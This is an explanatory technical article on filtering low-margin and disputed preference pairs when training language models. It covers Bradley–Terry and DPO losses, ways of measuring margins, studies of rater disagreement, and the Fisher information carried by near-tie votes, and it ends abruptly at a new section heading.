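# Filtering low-margin and disputed preference pairs: what is removed, noise or useful hard examples

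## What is a low-margin or disputed preference pair?

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further on preference pairs so that it produces the kind of answer people want. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, the better one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The label may come from one paid rater, several raters, or another language model acting as a judge. UltraFeedback, a public dataset used in much of the research on filtering preference pairs, holds about 61,000 pairs, with labels based on ratings by language models.

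A preference pair may be low-margin or disputed because the two responses are about equally good, raters disagree, or a scoring model rates the rejected response above the chosen one. Many developers delete these pairs before training because they assume the labels are mostly noise. That assumption may be wrong for pairs that are close because they depend on a fine point that easier comparisons don't cover. Evaluating a filter requires knowing how it identifies close or disputed pairs, and there are at least six ways to do this.

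### The Bradley–Terry model and two loss functions

Most of the methods rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers the first response to the second depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

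If two responses score 2.0 and 1.0, a difference of 1, the rater picks the first with probability 0.73. A difference of 3 raises that to 0.95, and a difference of 0.1 lowers it to 0.52. So under this model, the label on a close pair will often favor the lower-scoring response even though nobody has made a mistake.

Nobody observes the scores directly. A reward model, usually a language model whose last layer puts out a single number, estimates them from preference pairs. Developers fit it by minimizing this loss, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

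$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The quantity inside the brackets is the margin, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. A margin of +2 gives a loss of 0.13, a margin of zero gives 0.69, and a margin of −2 gives 2.13. During training, each pair pushes its margin upward with a strength of $1-\sigma(\text{margin})$, which is 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88 in the same three cases. A pair that the model ranks against its label, with a margin of −2, therefore pushes about seven times as hard as one that it ranks correctly with a margin of +2. This extra weight helps correct the model when the label is right, but a wrong label gets the same weight.

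Once the reward model exists, developers can use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ on the pairs themselves, against a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a copy from before this training began:

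$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward-model loss with an implicit margin in place of the score difference. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference, and 0.1 is a common setting. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response from −50 to −46 and lowers that of the rejected one from −48 to −54. The changes are +4 and −6, which differ by 10. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives an implicit margin of 1.0, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31.

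The loss would be just as low if the chosen response had fallen from −50 to −55 while the rejected one fell from −48 to −63, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. This fall in the probability of the chosen response along with the rejected one is called likelihood displacement. One of the standard reasons for filtering out pairs of similar responses is the suspicion that they cause it.

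### Six ways to measure closeness or dispute

| Measure | How to obtain it | Sign of a close or disputed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Rater votes | Ask several people to compare the two responses | Votes on both sides, or a mean near zero |
| Rating gap | Subtract the rejected response's rating from the chosen one's | A small gap |
| Reward-model margin | Subtract the scores of a separately trained reward model | A margin near zero or below it |
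| Ensemble mean and spread | Compute the margin with several reward models; take the average and the standard deviation | A mean near zero or below it, or a large spread |
| Implicit margin | Compare log-probabilities before and after DPO training | A margin near zero or below it |
| Held-out DPO loss | Train with DPO on part of the data and compute the loss on the rest | A high loss |

The rating gap is the easiest of these to compute, because the ratings already exist. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this gap to define a pair's difficulty, with smaller gaps meaning harder pairs. They point out that the gap can never be negative. The dataset's builders chose each label from the ratings, so the ratings cannot contradict it. Likewise, a reward model's margin cannot contradict labels that the same model assigned. Finding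 disputed labels requires a second judgment from a source that did not produce them.

Raters can prefer one response to another even when they give both the same score. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, raters scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, then said which of the two they preferred and how strongly. The scores and preferences correlate at 0.90, yet raters showed a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. A five-point scale is coarse, so two answers can both deserve a 3 even when one is plainly better. The correlation also probably overstates how well ratings predict preferences in general, since the same people gave both judgments in one sitting.

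An ensemble of reward models can distinguish near-ties from disagreements, which a single reward model cannot do. For example, five reward models might give one pair the margins 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and another pair the margins 3, −3, 2, −2 and 0.5. The mean is 0.1 for both pairs, but the models agree that the responses in the first pair are close in quality and disagree about which response in the second pair is better.

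Unlike the other measures, the implicit margin depends on a particular language model at a particular moment. Before DPO begins, the model and its reference are identical, so every implicit margin is zero. Measuring it therefore requires some training, though a small run is enough. Held-out DPO loss, which Pang and colleagues credit to Gao and colleagues (2025), is a function of the implicit margin. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a margin of zero, and a higher loss means the margin is negative. Because the model has not trained on the held-out pair, it cannot simply have memorized the label.

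### Size and sign

Suppose a reward model gives three pairs margins of +4, +0.2 and −4. Discarding pairs with margins within 1 of zero removes only the +0.2 pair, while discarding pairs with negative margins removes only the −4 pair. Ranking the pairs by signed margin and keeping the top third removes both, without distinguishing the near-tie from the pair where the model disagrees with the label.

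Papers differ on whether a margin keeps its sign. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward-model margin and the implicit margin as absolute values, and includes an example that shows what information this loses. In a public dataset labelled by a reward model, the reward model preferred the incorrect answer in one pair by 6.2 points. The language model's implicit margin on the same pair was −5.5, in favour of the correct answer. Both margins are far from zero, but they have opposite signs, and the label is wrong. A filter that discards pairs with small reward-model margins would keep this pair.

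*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained one model on UltraFeedback pairs with reward-model margins near zero and another on the pairs with the most negative margins. The first model had a win rate of 73% and the second 26%. An experiment that treats both kinds of pair as "low margin" may therefore mainly measure the damage from reversed labels.

### How far the measures agree

The six measures pick out substantially different pairs, so the choice among them affects which pairs a filter removes. Deng and colleagues computed reward-model margins on UltraFeedback with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, then the best-ranked reward model of its size on a public leaderboard. They computed implicit margins with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. The two margins hardly correlated. Pairs with strongly positive implicit margins had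 reward-model margins across the whole range, including strongly negative ones. The pattern held on all four datasets they plotted.

This is probably because the reward model and the DPO-trained model respond to different features of the text. Noise in the implicit margin is a less likely cause, despite how little training went into it, because implicit margins from a 1-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model agreed closely, so the measure is at least repeatable. But both models belong to the Llama 3.2 family and may share the same quirks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be.

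Ratings do a little better. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports correlations of 0.29 to 0.35 between the rating gap in UltraFeedback and the difference in implicit reward after training with several baseline versions of DPO. The 0.35 comes from versions whose loss function took the true rating gaps as input. Correlations of this size mean that one measure accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

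So two teams can both report dropping "the low-margin half" of a dataset and have dropped largely different pairs. If their margin measures are unrelated, the pairs that both filters remove will make up only a quarter of the dataset. This probably explains some of the contradictory advice in the field. Huang and colleagues cite studies that gained from selecting pairs with large reward-model margins and others that gained from selecting pairs with small implicit margins. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also selects difficult pairs by their implicit gap. These recommendations are compatible if the margins measure different things.

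Small margins are common whichever measure is used. Pang and colleagues found a rating gap below 1.0 in about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback, and in about half of a smaller dataset of 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. Deng and colleagues found that both reward-model margins and implicit margins cluster around zero on UltraFeedback and on two older datasets, one of summaries and one of dialogues. With so many pairs at small margins, the choice of threshold greatly changes how many count as difficult. At a cut-off of 0.5, Pang and colleagues count 7,387 difficult pairs in UltraFeedback, about 12% of the total. A cut-off of 1.0 would include roughly four times as many.

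### Four things that a low or negative margin can indicate

For the prompt "How many days does February have in 2028?", the chosen response says 28 and the rejected one says 29. The pair is mislabelled because 2028 is a leap year, and any careful rater who wants a true answer would reverse the label. The rater may have been in a hurry, or the judge model may have got the calendar wrong. Training on the pair teaches the model something false, so a filter that removes it is working as intended.

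Suppose someone asks for a subject line for an email that moves Tuesday's meeting to Thursday. One response is "Tuesday meeting moved to Thursday" and the other is "Meeting moved from Tuesday to Thursday". Two raters who had to choose might choose differently, but neither would care much. The label for a near-tie like this reflects a very slight preference or an accident, so it isn't exactly wrong.

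A contested pair can also produce the same even split, because raters want different things. Suppose a user writes, "My friend wants to know what I think of her novel. It isn't good. What should I tell her?" One response advises saying so plainly and naming two specific faults she could fix. The other advises praising what works and leaving the rest until she asks. Raters who value candour choose the first, raters who value tact choose the second, and more time to think would not bring them to agree. Each vote reflects what that rater wants, but averaging the votes loses this information. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a margin of zero to any pair on which raters split evenly, so it cannot distinguish indifference from firm disagreement.

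A final example is the prompt "Is $2^{11}-1$ a prime number?" The chosen response says no, because 2047 is 23 times 89. The rejected response says yes, and confidently states that 11 is prime and that numbers of this form with a prime exponent are the Mersenne primes. The label is correct, but a small reward model may still score the false answer higher because it reads well and most of it sounds familiar. The pair is then hard for that model, meaning that the model learns the label slowly or never learns it. The same pair may be easy for a stronger model. Difficulty in this sense depends on the model as well as the pair, unlike a labelling error, which is an error for everyone who applies the same standard.

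The February and prime-number pairs can both have negative margins, the first because a competent reward model disagrees with a wrong label, and the second because a weak reward model misjudges the responses. A filter that uses only the margin can't distinguish these cases. The meeting and novel pairs can both have margins near zero. The categories also overlap. A pair may be hard for a model precisely because the responses differ only slightly in quality, and whether a pair counts as contested or mislabelled depends on whether the developer has settled on a single standard for raters.

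### What published recipes discard

Raters have graded preferences by strength since at least Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), where they picked a response and then said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (the last option also covered "unsure"). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar four-level scale. For both the reward model and DPO, Meta trained on pairs in the top two levels and discarded the rest as too similar. The report also describes a different filter, used on code examples in another stage of training. Meta kept only responses that earned a perfect score from a judge model, and benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate share of the challenging prompts. The team then revised some of the hardest examples until they passed. Because this filter applied to single responses rather than pairs,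 the case does not show that the preference filter did similar harm, but it does show strict quality filtering removing hard examples along with bad ones.

Wang and colleagues filtered on disagreement instead of strength. Three to five raters compared each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each pair, they took the three most similar votes and discarded the pair if those votes spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of the tasks. They then averaged the three votes, rounded the mean to the nearest whole number, and discarded the 22% of samples that came out at zero, such as a pair with votes of −1, −1 and +1. That left 7,118 pairs. Three votes that fall on both sides of zero and span at most two points must be a mixture of −1 and +1, which always rounds to zero, so in every surviving pair with three retained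 votes, all three favor the same response. Three votes of "slightly better" for the same response survive, although Llama 3's rule would discard a "slightly better" pair. A pair with votes of 1, 1, 2 and −3 also survives, because the procedure drops the −3 as an outlier.

Recent recipes that rely on judge models tend to specify a minimum gap in points. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained small models to transcribe scanned pages in Brazilian Portuguese. A judge model scored five candidate transcriptions of each page out of 1,000, and the ten possible pairings per page yielded 237,260 candidate pairs. They dropped a pair if both transcriptions scored below 800. If the better one scored at least 900, they required a gap of at least 200 points; if it scored between 800 and 900, they required 400. After these and some further checks, 49,170 pairs remained, about 21%.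 Under these thresholds no rejected transcription can score above 800, so the training data contain no comparisons between a very good transcription and a slightly better one. They argued that when the two responses are close, the updates for the chosen and rejected ones become similar and learning suffers. A large contrast probably suits their main aim, which was to stop the models from repeating text endlessly. It is less clear that the same thresholds would suit a developer who cares about the last few errors on a page.

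Developers can also avoid creating close pairs in the first place. For part of its preference data, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, takes the chosen response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected response from one with 0.6 billion. The team suspected that an earlier attempt with judged pairs had failed because nearly all the responses came from capable models, so the chosen and rejected answers differed too little. The labels in the constructed pairs are based on model size. Because larger models also write longer answers, the team limited the difference in length to 100 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) for conversational data.

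Not all filters remove low-margin pairs. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) computes the margin from the log-probabilities that the reference model gives the two responses before any preference training. It keeps the central 95% of pairs and discards both extremes, on the view that pairs with very large margins in either direction add little to training. On its 5,733 raw pairs, the accepted range ran from −0.174 to 0.208, so a pair with a margin of zero falls near the middle of that range.

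## When raters disagree, is one of them wrong?

HelpSteer2-Preference drops a pair when its raters' votes are too far apart. This makes sense if one of the raters made a mistake, but less sense if raters can reasonably disagree about the pair. Raters disagree often enough that this distinction affects a large part of most datasets.

### Agreement rates

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the labels of Anthropic researchers with those of the crowd workers who built the company's preference dataset. On about 320 pairs, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random labels. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and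 a separate group who labelled none of it agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, four people rated each pair, and agreement averaged 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task.

Differences in instructions may explain part of the gap in agreement between the two companies. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let workers decide what "helpful" meant, while OpenAI wrote detailed instructions and answered its contractors' questions in a shared chat. Screening is a less likely explanation. OpenAI screened the contractors who labelled its training data, but its other group of contractors took no screening test and agreed more. Near-ties don't obviously explain Anthropic's figure, because the dataset already excluded pairs on which the worker had chosen the weakest level of preference.

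An agreement rate can't show why people disagree. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each rater independently misses it with probability $e$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

An agreement rate of 72.6% then implies that $e$ is about 0.16, so roughly one vote in six is a mistake. Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but people split evenly on a share $c$ of the pairs because their tastes differ, and agree on the rest. Agreement is then $1 - c/2$, and the same 72.6% implies that 55% of the pairs are contested. Agreement would also be 72.6% if those 55% were near-ties and raters picked at random.

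Collecting more votes per pair helps a little in telling random mistakes from divided tastes. With four raters, the model of random mistakes predicts a 2–2 split on 11% of pairs, and the model of divided tastes predicts 21%. But telling divided tastes from indifference, which splits votes just as evenly, requires other information, such as how strongly each rater feels or whether they would give the same answer again.

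### Causes of disagreement in two datasets

Most public datasets give one label per pair, so users can't see whether raters disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used the individual votes from two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with votes from four of its 189 raters, who could call a response significantly better or slightly better, or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs and three to five raters per pair, who scored each response separately on a five-point scale. The team counted a one-point gap between the two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They also restored the high-disagreement pairs that the standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out, which let them see what a disagreement filter removes.

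The team called a pair "diverging" if its raters favored different responses, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. At least one rater therefore had to feel strongly, which excludes many near-ties. By this definition 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were diverging. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes:

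| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
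| Refusals | One way of refusing against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. In one MultiPref pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses ran to 356 and 53 words. The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" can be read in several ways, and one response described such a server while the other imitated its command line.

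Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, rather than errors, influence more than 75% of the disagreements. That figure is probably too high. The researchers inferred the causes from the text of the pairs, and two responses nearly always differ in length or layout, so they could usually find a reason for a disagreement. They could not tell from the text whether a rater had clicked without reading. Even their "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses, which some raters notice and others miss, but not inattention. When three of the researchers classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (0.59 and 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance). The categories are therefore usable, but the 75% is better read as the share of disagreements that have a plausible explanation other than error.

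### A split vote among consistent raters

Suppose a user asks, "How long should I boil an egg?" The short response is "About eight minutes." The long one gives separate times for soft, medium and hard yolks, with adjustments for large eggs and eggs straight from the fridge. Ann and Ben imagine someone standing at the stove and strongly prefer the short response. Cara and Dev think the question has no answer until you know how firm the yolk should be, so they strongly prefer the long one. All four would vote the same way if you asked them again next week, and they would split the same way over a short and a long response about cooking rice.

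The vote is 2–2, and none of the four has made a mistake. If the developer brings in a fifth rater to break the tie, the label depends on who that rater is. Over thousands of similar pairs, the short response will win some and the long response others, so the dataset will look noisy about length even though no rater has contradicted themselves. Relabelling can't fix this, but a more specific prompt might. If the user had asked for a soft-boiled egg, Cara and Dev would have had no reason to want the other times, though a rater who simply likes long answers would still have chosen the long response.

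A majority vote also makes a divided preference look stronger than it is. Suppose 60% of all raters prefer the short response, as Ann and Ben do. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on individual votes should give it a 0.60 chance of winning, a margin of 0.41. But a majority of five random raters will choose the short response 68% of the time, so a model trained on majority labels should learn a margin of 0.77.

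### How reward models and judges score these pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every individual vote. To measure how decisive each model was, they averaged the probability it gave to whichever response it scored higher. On MultiPref, the average was 0.762 with majority labels and 0.647 with individual votes, which is consistent with the egg example.

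Ideally, a reward model would be less decisive about diverging pairs than about pairs on which raters agree. The team tested whether the reward models met this standard, and ran a similar test on a language-model judge by counting how often it named a winner instead of a tie. The reward-model figures below are for models trained on majority labels.

| Type of pair | Reward model, MultiPref | Reward model, HelpSteer2 | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
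|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposes the majority | 0.786 | 0.751 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters call it a tie | 0.663 | 0.673 | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.722 | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, with strong votes on both sides | 0.820 | 0.731 | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, both the reward model and the judge treated diverging pairs much like agreed ones. The HelpSteer2 results are less clear, because the judge's 57.3% for diverging pairs is slightly closer to its figure for ties than to the one for agreed pairs. The judge still picked a winner as often for pairs with strong votes on both sides as for agreed pairs.

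So a filter on small reward-model margins will remove many near-ties but leave most contested pairs in place. The team tested nearly this filter, using a small margin as the sign of a diverging pair. They scored it by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random diverging pair has a smaller margin than a random agreed pair. The reward models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

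Contested pairs are even harder to spot in datasets labelled by a judge model, such as UltraFeedback, because the judge picks one response and there are no human votes to show the disagreement. Its choice can also be predictable. When human raters disagreed about whether complying or refusing was better, the judge chose the response that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. In a separate test with ambiguous prompts, it scored responses that covered several readings at 8.48 out of 10 on average, and responses that asked for clarification at 6.94. A developer who wants a model to ask what the user means would therefore get labels that discourage this.

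### A reward model that predicts disagreement

To make disagreement visible, Zhang and colleagues replaced the single score for each response with a normal distribution, whose mean $\mu$ is the expected reward and whose standard deviation $\sigma$ reflects how much raters differ. During training, the difference between two responses then has the distribution

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

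The correlation $\rho$ accounts for raters judging similar responses similarly, and it increases with the share of raters who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each kind of vote matches the actual share.

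If two responses have equal means and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of raters will call the pair a tie and almost none will feel strongly. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong votes, split evenly between the two responses. The Bradley–Terry model would give each response a 0.5 probability of being preferred in both cases.

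The new model picked the preferred response about as accurately as the standard one, with 66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref and 68.4% against 68.3% on HelpSteer2. Its AUROC for finding diverging pairs rose to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicts how many raters will give a response each of the five possible scores, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, though its accuracy fell to 65.9%. These scores improve on models that did no better than chance, but they are still weak. At 0.615, the model ranks a random agreed pair as more divisive than a random diverging one about 38% of the time, so a developer who deleted every pair it flagged would lose many that raters agreed on.

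### Label variation as signal

The argument that disagreement carries information is older than preference training. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. Workers all agreed on a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence that only hints that antibiotics treat typhus, by describing the use of DDT against the insects that carry it while antibiotics were in short supply. Their disagreement reflects real vagueness in the sentence. Aroyo and Welty also found that more precise guidelines reduced disagreement without improving quality, because the guidelines forced workers into choices they might not believe were right.

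Aroyo and Welty treated only some dissent as informative. They set aside the least clear sentences, then marked workers as low quality if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with anyone else either. Ann and Ben would pass this test because they agree with each other, while someone clicking at random would probably fail. But the method needs many votes. The distribution of answers settled only at about 15 workers per sentence, and preference datasets rarely have more than five raters per pair.

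Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, extended the case to language data in general. She argued that the usual practice of minimizing variation assumes a single true label, although people may also differ because the task is subjective or several answers are plausible. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or administrative errors, and as signal when the task makes raters draw on their own beliefs and experience. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not assume in advance that variation is one or the other. That seems right for preference pairs, since the same 3–1 vote could come from a minority view or from one person misreading the prompt.

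### Raters who disagree with themselves

If dissenting votes reflect stable tastes, raters should repeat them when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use remembered information about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, which is slightly lower than the rate at which OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other. If raters in general were this inconsistent, that alone would be enough to explain their disagreements with one another.

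The sample is small, with a margin of error of at least ten percentage points, and people are not used to having opinions about how a chatbot should use its memory. Choices were also less stable when the original choice was only "slightly better", and the researchers kept only the "much better" choices for testing models. This supports discarding weak preferences, as Meta did for Llama 3. It also suggests that when raters vote strongly for opposite responses, the raters are more likely to have a real difference of opinion.

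Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make the most developed case against reading disagreement as a difference in values. Drawing on survey research, they argue that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses out of 100, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The team examined 44 cases in which a rater gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% to the absence of any real preference, 32% to opinions formed on the spot and 9% to confusion about the task. The cases were chosen for being inconsistent, so these shares don't show how common inconsistency is.

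In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, when the same person rated two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone wouldn't explain these raters' inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content. That argument is reasonable, but whether a rater was careless or had no opinion may not matter much to a developer deciding what to filter, since the vote gives no information about values in either case.

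They also accept that comparing two concrete responses is often easier than rating something abstract, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their evidence is therefore stronger for value-laden ratings than for ordinary preference pairs.

Misread instructions are harder to detect. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each will vote consistently, so asking them again won't expose the misreading. If the developer had one of these definitions in mind, the other two raters are applying the wrong standard, and clearer instructions would fix the problem. But all three followed the instructions if the developer left the word open, as Anthropic did in 2022.

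### Whose views a majority vote drops

Some disagreement exists only because raters have to pick one response. Two people who like both responses can choose different ones. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports an evaluation in which people could select several responses to the same prompt and usually did. For 79% of prompts, keeping only one winner would discard at least one other response that also met the threshold for majority support.

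In other cases, the outvoted raters disagree because they hold a different view. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fits rules that predict which content each demographic group will judge unsafe, and compares them with rules fitted to the majority vote. The majority-vote rules were closest to those of women, white raters, Gen Z raters and raters with a college degree, each the majority group in its category. A model trained on majority labels would miss some of the content that smaller groups consider harmful. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, adds that a project can raise its score on standard agreement statistics by removing the raters who differ.

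These studies also have trouble ruling out noise. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts in a dataset with three raters per post, and acknowledges that a 2–1 split might mean only that one rater misread the post.

Filtering raters by how consistent they are with themselves would probably affect different people than filtering them by agreement with others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the variation in self-consistency, so this filter is less likely to remove one group's views. It still wouldn't be neutral. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored content 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm scores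 may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Few developers could apply this filter now, because most preference datasets don't include repeat ratings of the same response by the same person.

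## How much can a learner get from a near-tie?

Even careful raters split on close pairs. Whether those pairs are worth keeping depends on how much the learner can infer from each vote about the scores it is estimating. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which is higher when an observation allows a more precise estimate of an unknown quantity. Fisher information adds up over independent votes, and the standard error of the best available estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

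### The information in one vote

To calculate the information, assume that the score of a response is a weighted sum of its features:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers describing the response, and $w$ holds the weights that the learner has to estimate. This fits reward models fairly well, because their last layer computes a weighted sum of features that the rest of the network extracts from the text. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* why a reward model must predict scores from features, whereas the classical Bradley–Terry method gives each competitor its own score. The classical method works when a few chatbots are compared many times, but a reward model has very few comparisons per response and must also score responses that weren't in its training data.

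Let $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$ be the difference between the features of the two responses. The margin is then $w \cdot z$, and the first response wins with probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot z)$. Write $h = 1$ if the rater picks the first response and $h = 0$ otherwise. The log-likelihood of the vote is

$$\ell = h \log p + (1-h)\log(1-p)$$

and its derivative with respect to $w$ is $(h-p)\,z$. So each vote pushes the weights along $z$, by an amount equal to the gap between the vote and the prediction. At the true weights, these pushes average to zero. The Fisher information is their average square:

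$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[(h-p)^2\big]\, z z^\top = p(1-p)\, z z^\top$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ depends on how evenly raters split, and the matrix $zz^\top$ depends on how much the responses differ and in which features. Suppose three pairs have feature differences of the same length but in different directions, so that raters split 50/50, 90/10 and 99/1. Then $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, 0.09 and about 0.01, respectively. A vote that everyone could have predicted gives very little information. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare such a vote to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.

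With 100 votes on each pair, the standard error of the estimated margin is 0.2 for the 50/50 pair and about 1 for the 99/1 pair. The learner still knows which response is better in the 99/1 pair, because its margin is 4.6. Votes on a near-tie measure the size of the margin well, but they are a poor way to tell which response is better.

### Similar responses and trade-offs

Two responses can be close because they are nearly the same or because they have opposite strengths. Suppose a user asks how vaccines work, and raters give thoroughness and clarity a weight of 1 each. The total information in the table, which is the sum of the diagonal of the information matrix, equals $p(1-p)$ times the squared length of $z$.

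| Pair | Feature difference $z$ | Margin | Vote split | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response is more thorough, the other clearer | (2, −2) | 0 | 50/50 | 2.0 |
| One response is better on both | (2, 2) | 4 | 98/2 | 0.14 |
| The responses are almost identical | (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 50/50 | 0.005 |

One vote on the trade-off pair carries as much information as 14 votes on the clear pair or 400 votes on the almost identical pair. When two responses are almost identical, the margin is small whatever the weights are, so a vote adds almost no information. The two subject lines for the email about Tuesday's meeting are such a pair, and a developer could delete thousands like it and lose very little information. A vote on the trade-off pair shows how much clarity raters will give up for thoroughness, which no number of clear pairs could show because the better response in those wins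 on both features.

A filter that removes small margins can't distinguish these two kinds of near-tie, because it calculates $w \cdot z$, which is zero for both, and ignores the length of $z$. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* uses the entropy of the predicted vote as a measure of information, which has the same problem because the entropy is also highest when the two responses are identical. To remove only the uninformative near-ties, a developer could measure how far apart the two responses are in the reward model's last layer and delete a near-tie only if that distance is small.

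Some trade-off pairs are also contested pairs, like the short and long answers about boiling an egg. If half the raters give most weight to thoroughness and the other half to clarity, the learner estimates roughly an average of the two groups' weights. A single reward model has to use that average, even though it may not match any rater's weights.

A learner needs some fairly clear pairs as well as near-ties. The pair with $z = (2,-2)$ is informative about the difference between the two weights but not about their sum, because multiplying both weights by ten would leave its margin at zero. From a dataset of only such pairs, a learner could tell that thoroughness and clarity matter equally, but not whether raters care about either of them. The information about the overall scale of the weights is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the squared margin. It is zero when the margin is zero, peaks at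 a margin of about 2.4, where raters split 92/8, and then falls again, so very clear pairs add little.

### Choosing which pairs to label

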